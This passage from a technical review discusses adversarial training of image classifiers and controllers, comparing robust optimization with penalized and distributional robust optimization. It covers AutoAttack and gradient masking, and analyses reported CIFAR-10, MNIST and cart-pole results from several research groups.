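The norm also matters, because a model that resists an attack limited in one norm may fail against an attack limited in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attack that can shift each value by up to 8/255 can move the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. An attack limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5 cannot move the image that far, but it can shift a single colour value by 0.5, about sixteen times the first attack's limit.

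A model can also look robust because the attack on it fails. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct label 2 points above the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss then changes by about 0.12 per point. Multiplying all the network's scores by 50 changes no prediction, and the same perturbations still fool it. But the gradient at this image falls to about 10⁻⁴², which usually becomes zero in single precision. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the measured accuracy rises although the model is no more robust.

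AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) is designed to expose this failure. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that does not flatten when the model's scores are scaled up. The third searches for the nearest point at which the prediction changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. The resulting accuracy is still an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist, but it is much harder to inflate than a PGD score.

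### An early win on MNIST

In 2017, before AutoAttack existed, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ERM, with penalized DRO, and with RO using three different attacks (single-step, repeated single-step and PGD). They used smooth activations in all the networks and set ε by the matching rule. At the penalty weight they used for DRO, the inner problem is strongly concave for 98% of the training images.

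Every method classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. The DRO model made the fewest errors under PGD attacks, whether they were limited in Euclidean distance or in the maximum norm. With half the penalty and larger attacks, the differences between the methods were less clear.

In a further test they trained the RO models in the maximum norm and kept the Euclidean cost for DRO. At a small training budget, DRO performed as well as RO. At a large one, it did better on unaltered images and against attacks too small to see, but worse against large attacks, especially in the maximum norm. The way they matched the two methods may explain part of this pattern. They set ε to the average, over images, of the largest pixel change made by the DRO adversary. They note that this value is relatively large because a Euclidean adversary concentrates on a few pixels. RO therefore trained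 against perturbations of that size in every pixel at once, which helps it against large attacks and reduces its accuracy elsewhere.

The paper also describes the DRO model as having a more stable loss surface, which refers to how the trained model responds to its inputs, not to how training behaves. For each model, Sinha and colleagues ran the penalized adversary on the test images and recorded the average squared distance that it moved them. If the loss rises by g per unit of distance and the penalty is γ per unit of squared distance, the adversary maximizes gd − γd² and moves the image by d = g/(2γ). The squared distance is therefore about g²/(4γ²), which reflects the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. It differed between methods by orders of magnitude and was almost always smallest for DRO. A hundredfold difference in squared distance corresponds to a tenfold difference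 in the gradient. This ranking is expected, since DRO was trained against the same adversary.

All the attacks in the study follow gradients, so a model with small gradients might have resisted them without being robust. This is less of a concern for the DRO model, because the weak-duality bound also holds for the test images and, where the inner problem is strongly concave, does not depend on how well a particular attack performs.

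Other groups had less success with penalized DRO. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, report that Staib and Jegelka found both penalized DRO and their own distributional method less robust than RO with PGD on MNIST. Bui, Le and colleagues also tried penalized DRO and could not get reasonable performance from it.

### A price that adapts during training

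Bui and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fixed price. With γ fixed, each example's attack depends on that example alone, as in RO. They let the price respond to the whole batch, which brings back the shared budget of constrained DRO. Their moving cost equals the distance moved as long as this is below ε. Beyond ε it rises 1/τ times as fast, about 64 times in their CIFAR-10 setting. Each training step has three parts:

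1. The adversary perturbs the batch by gradient ascent on the loss, and the moving cost pulls each image back towards its original.
2. If the average cost is below ε, the price falls; if it is above ε, the price rises.
3. The learner takes a gradient step on the perturbed images.

When τ is above zero, the adversary can move an input beyond ε but is penalized for doing so. As τ shrinks to zero, such moves become impossible and the method becomes RO. The framework also covers other training losses, including TRADES; MART, which gives more weight to examples the model is unsure of; and AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm.

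| Network and test images | Training loss | RO version | DRO version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 1,000 images | PGD | 42.5% | 44.8% | 2.3 |
| | TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 0.8 |
| | MART | 48.2% | 49.1% | 0.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10, 10,000 images | PGD | 52.12% | 52.98% | 0.86 |
| | TRADES | 53.82% | 54.45% | 0.63 |
| | AWP | 53.91% | 54.40% | 0.49 |

An accuracy near 45% has a standard error, from sampling alone, of 1.6 points with 1,000 test images and 0.5 points with 10,000. No single row is conclusive, but all six gains and the corresponding gains on MNIST and CIFAR-100 are positive, so a small advantage is likely. The advantage shrinks when the baseline is stronger. The largest gain is over a PGD baseline that was also trained on unaltered images and reached only 42.5%. In the WideResNet runs, Bui and colleagues dropped the unaltered images from that baseline's training, and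 the gain fell below one point. In the three-seed comparison by Liu and colleagues, the same method beat RO by 0.3 points at the best epoch.

A soft boundary lets the adversary move slightly beyond ε, which could by itself explain the gain. By the end of training, 78% of the colour values had changed by more than ε, though none by more than 1.1ε, and the largest change averaged 0.034 instead of 0.031. To test this explanation, Bui and colleagues retrained RO with larger boxes. Averaged over PGD attacks of six sizes, RO improved by 0.75 points with ε = 0.034 and lost 0.07 with ε = 0.037, while the DRO version improved by 3.08. The larger changes thus account for about a quarter of the gain under PGD.

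The largest differences appear on MNIST under attacks beyond the training radius of 0.3. At a radius of 0.4, TRADES kept 0.6% accuracy and its DRO version 94.5%. These attacks used only PGD. AutoAttack results exist only at 0.3, where the two models differed by 1.3 points. Because the gap grows so abruptly under a single gradient-based attack, it needs confirmation from an attack that doesn't rely on gradients.

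### How separate attacks waste moving cost

A fixed penalty on perturbations can also fail because the adversary searches badly. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues keep the penalty fixed and improve the search. They start from the idea that an adversary who attacks each example separately may move the examples farther in total than necessary to produce the same set of perturbed inputs.

Suppose two inputs lie on a line at 0 and 1, and an attack moves the first to 3 and the second to 2. The total squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 instead lowers it to 4 + 4 = 8 and produces the same two perturbed inputs, so the total loss is unchanged if the labels agree. An attack is cyclically monotone if no such exchange, among any number of examples, lowers the total squared distance. The Monge gap is the average squared distance that the best exchange would remove. Since an exchange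 leaves the expected loss unchanged and lowers the penalty, an attack with Monge gap M falls short of the best attack by at least γM. The best attack therefore has a Monge gap of zero, even if the loss is highly irregular.

Plain gradient ascent does not ensure this in two or more dimensions, as the earlier example with two elongated peaks shows. Exchanging the two endpoints in that example raises the adversary's average objective only from 259 to 272, whereas letting both inputs use the endpoint near the higher peak raises it to 403.

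Such a failure can stop training at the wrong point. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues turn the example into a training problem with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. The loss is θ times the height of the surface above a baseline, which they set to the average height of the two endpoints that separate ascent finds. At θ = 1 the learner's computed gradient is therefore exactly zero, so θ never changes. With both inputs near the higher peak, the gradient is about 160 and the learner correctly lowers θ. A plot of θ would look converged, even though θ = 1 is neither a minimum nor a stationary point of the true objective.

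### Two ways to coordinate the attack

The first remedy is multi-start particle ascent. For a batch of images, it works as follows:

1. Each image starts as its own candidate perturbation, and all the candidates go into a common pool.
2. Each image takes the candidate that is best by its own objective, the loss under its own label minus γ times the squared distance from the original. Several images may choose the same one.
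3. Every image improves its candidate by gradient ascent for a fixed number of steps.
4. The second and third steps repeat for a few rounds, and a final choice from the pool follows.

After the final choice, no image would score higher with another image's candidate, which guarantees cyclical monotonicity on the batch. The attack is not guaranteed to be better than separate ascent, because the first choice can replace an image's starting point with another that scores higher but leads to a lower peak. The method compares every image with every candidate, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size.

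The second remedy replaces the separate searches with one function T that maps any image to its perturbed version. By a classical theorem of optimal transport, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient, where the function has kinks). On a line this means that T never decreases, so two inputs cannot cross as they did in the example above. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues represent the convex function, called the potential, by a neural network with a single output. The network is convex in its input because the weights from one hidden layer to the next are positive and the activation functions are convex and increasing. The gradient of the potential with respect to the image is the perturbed image. At each training step, the adversary updates the potential's parameters by gradient ascent on the batch's average loss minus the penalty,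 then perturbs the batch. The learner then takes its usual step.

Unlike PGD, this adversary keeps its parameters from one training step to the next, as the discriminator in a GAN does. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe such networks as notoriously hard to train, and this method, the most robust of theirs, needed the most measures to keep its adversary stable. They start with a map that barely changes the images, scale the initial weights to keep signals from growing through the layers, and adapt the step size to the local curvature because a fixed step made training brittle.

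### CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radius 0.5

In the main experiment, each method starts from a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, followed by 50 epochs of adversarial training. RO uses ε = 0.5, and the penalized methods use a penalty of 30 per unit of squared distance. The comparison includes Sinkhorn DRO and a related method, Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO, both of which sample from a spread-out worst-case distribution. It also includes a map computed by an ordinary network with no convexity requirement. All attacks in the table have a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

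| Method | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RO | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Penalized DRO, separate ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00% | 53.12% | 49.61% | 6,241 s |
| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 6,396 s |
| Map from an ordinary network | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 11,051 s |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
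| Map from a convex potential | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

Plain penalized DRO is slightly less robust than RO here, and neither sampling method beats RO by more than 0.1 points. Only the models trained with the two coordinated attacks are clearly more robust than RO, by 4.2 and 7.5 points, and they are also more accurate on unaltered images. AutoAttack finds only 0.4 points more errors than PGD on the convex-potential model, compared with 3.1 on the RO model, so weak gradients are unlikely to explain the convex-potential model's score.

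The gains partly carry over to other changes in the data. On images with noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions, multi-start ascent averages 83.2% and the convex potential 82.8%, compared with 79.9% for RO and 81.9% for ordinary training. On two newly collected test sets of the same kind, both methods beat RO by 1.6 to 3.3 points, but ordinary training is still the most accurate.

It is less clear how reliable the headline figures are, because all methods used the same random seed and the image results have no error bars. A seven-point gap far exceeds the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, but without repeated runs nobody can tell how much the scores vary with the seed or whether some runs fail.

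The budgets also appear to be unmatched. With a penalty coefficient of 30, moving an image by 0.5 incurs a penalty of 30 × 0.5² = 7.5, so the penalized adversary would move it that far only if the loss rose by at least 7.5. A cross-entropy loss of 7.5 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 1 in 1,800. The penalized adversary must therefore make mostly shorter moves than RO's, yet training against it produces a model within 1.4 points of RO's.

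That suggests the RO run fell well short of its potential, and other results support this. Xiao and colleagues' RO model reached 50.8% under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 per colour value, which allows moves more than three times as long as the Euclidean radius of 0.5 used here. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, a network of similar size that Rice, Wong and Kolter trained with RO has been listed with a score of about 68% at the same radius of 0.5. The top models on the leaderboard, which use larger networks and generated training images, exceed 80%. The best DRO figure in the table is about ten points below Rice, Wong and Kolter's result with plain RO.

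Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues state that they did not aim to build a leading training pipeline and that their methods could be added to one. It is unknown whether the seven-point gain would remain in such a pipeline. The gains that Bui and colleagues reported shrank when the baseline improved.

### Is less waste the reason for the gain?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attribute the improvement to better transport, and the two most robust methods have the smallest estimated Monge gaps. But on images the transport should already be almost optimal, leaving little to improve.

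The RO adversary moves each image by at most 0.5. If all the images are at least 1 apart, matching one image to another's perturbed version requires a move of at least 0.5, so rematching cannot lower the total transport cost, and RO's Monge gap is exactly zero. Two images at distance 1 differ by about 4.6 levels out of 255 in a typical colour value, and different photographs differ by far more unless they are near-duplicates. The estimated gap for RO, 0.0008, must therefore come almost entirely from the estimation method, which replaces the exact transport cost with a smoothed approximation. Even if the estimate were accurate, a gap of that size would lower the penalized adversary's objective by only 30 × 0.0008 = 0.024. The gap does not predict robustness among the weaker methods either. Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO has seven times the gap of separate ascent and a higher AutoAttack score.

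The same distances make it hard for images to share candidates. Switching an image to a candidate at distance 1 would have to raise its loss by about 30 to be worthwhile, and switching to one farther away would have to raise it more. Cross-entropy losses of that size are rare, so nearly every image in a batch of 256 should keep its own candidate. Multi-start ascent then differs from separate ascent mainly in using 30 ascent steps instead of 20 and constant step sizes instead of adaptive ones. Running separate ascent with the multi-start settings would show how much of the 5.6-point difference is due to sharing.

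The paper's tests of different designs for the convex potential are evidence against monotonicity as the main cause of the gain. The last layer of the potential contains a quadratic term that can push images in a limited number of directions. With a small network and 16 directions, accuracy under PGD was 47.6%. It was 52.4% with 32 directions, still below RO, and 58.1% with 512. All these maps are cyclically monotone by construction, so monotonicity alone does not produce the gain. The ordinary-network map had the same depth and width as the convex one, but its description mentions no comparable quadratic term. If it lacked one, that could explain part of its much lower score.

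Another possible explanation is that a shared map produces a different kind of attack, because one function has to perturb every image and cannot fit its perturbations to the peculiarities of each. A map trained against one ResNet-18 also fooled four other ResNet-18 models on 82–91% of the images that fooled the first, and four vision transformers, a different type of network, on 73–81%. Perturbations that transfer this well exploit weaknesses that many models share, and training against them may teach a model something more general. Such perturbations would resemble the equilibrium attacks of Shafiee and colleagues, which have to be hard for every permitted model. No experiment has tested this explanation.

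### Computing costs

In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, penalized DRO took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. This is expected because penalized DRO and the other adversarial methods all spend nearly all their time on the inner ascent steps. Bui and colleagues' adaptive penalty weight adds one simple update per batch.

In the ResNet-18 experiment, plain penalized DRO took twice as long as RO, although both used 20 ascent steps. Multi-start ascent took 5.5 times as long as RO, the convex potential 6.1 times, the two sampling methods more than 9 times and the ordinary-network map 17 times. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that the convex potential trains faster than every other DRO baseline, but in their figures plain penalized DRO takes only a third of the time. They describe the figures as training times in the main text and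 as times per epoch in the appendix, which would make the totals fifty times larger but leave the ratios unchanged. RO never received the extra computation, so the experiment does not show how well it would have done with six times as many attack steps, restarts or epochs.

For Sinkhorn DRO, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first tried the multilevel estimator that makes the method computationally efficient in theory. On images, its gradients varied too much from draw to draw, so they switched to a slower sampler with eight sample points per image. The computation needed for sampling, which the proofs leave in their constants, was therefore an obstacle in practice.

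### Problems with few dimensions

Coordination is more likely to help when data points lie close together relative to the size of the attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. The adversary could change only the pole's mass and length. They trained each controller for 100 epochs and counted how many time steps, out of 1,000, it kept the pole up.

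| Method | Original cart and pole | Heavier pole | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 186 | 179 | 158 |
| RO | 345 | 286 | 244 |
| Penalized DRO, separate ascent | 342 | 279 | 238 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 570 | 426 | 340 |
| Map from a convex potential | 829 | 725 | 473 |

Here many training points do have neighbours within reach, so sharing candidates can matter. RO and separate ascent perform almost identically, as in the image experiment, and coordination makes a large difference. The standard errors are below 10 steps, but they cover repeated trials of a trained controller, not repeated training. Results for separate ascent at other prices suggest that training adds considerable variation. On the original cart it scored 383, 255 and 342 at prices of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with no clear trend. The convex potential's lead is larger than these swings. Multi-start ascent scored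 516 at the lowest price and the strongest sampling method scored 507, a difference smaller than the swings.

Some of the advantage may come from faster learning. The ordinary controller lasted only 186 steps even on the original cart, so it had not yet learned the task. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test in which both controllers mastered the original cart, lasting at least 399 of the 400 steps allowed. With a heavier pole, the ordinary controller lasted 150 steps and the one trained with penalized DRO lasted 334. Under stronger gravity, they lasted 190 and 399 steps. The robust controller also learned the original task in fewer episodes. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the perturbations made it explore more. They did not compare it with RO, because the distance that the penalized adversary moves depends on the controller and changes as it learns, so no single ε would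 match it.

A one-dimensional regression problem separates the two possible benefits of coordination. On a line, separate ascent with small enough steps is always cyclically monotone, so coordination cannot save any moving cost. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shifted the data, multi-start ascent still gave a lower test loss than separate ascent, averaged over ten runs. The gain came from using points reached from other examples to escape poor local maxima.
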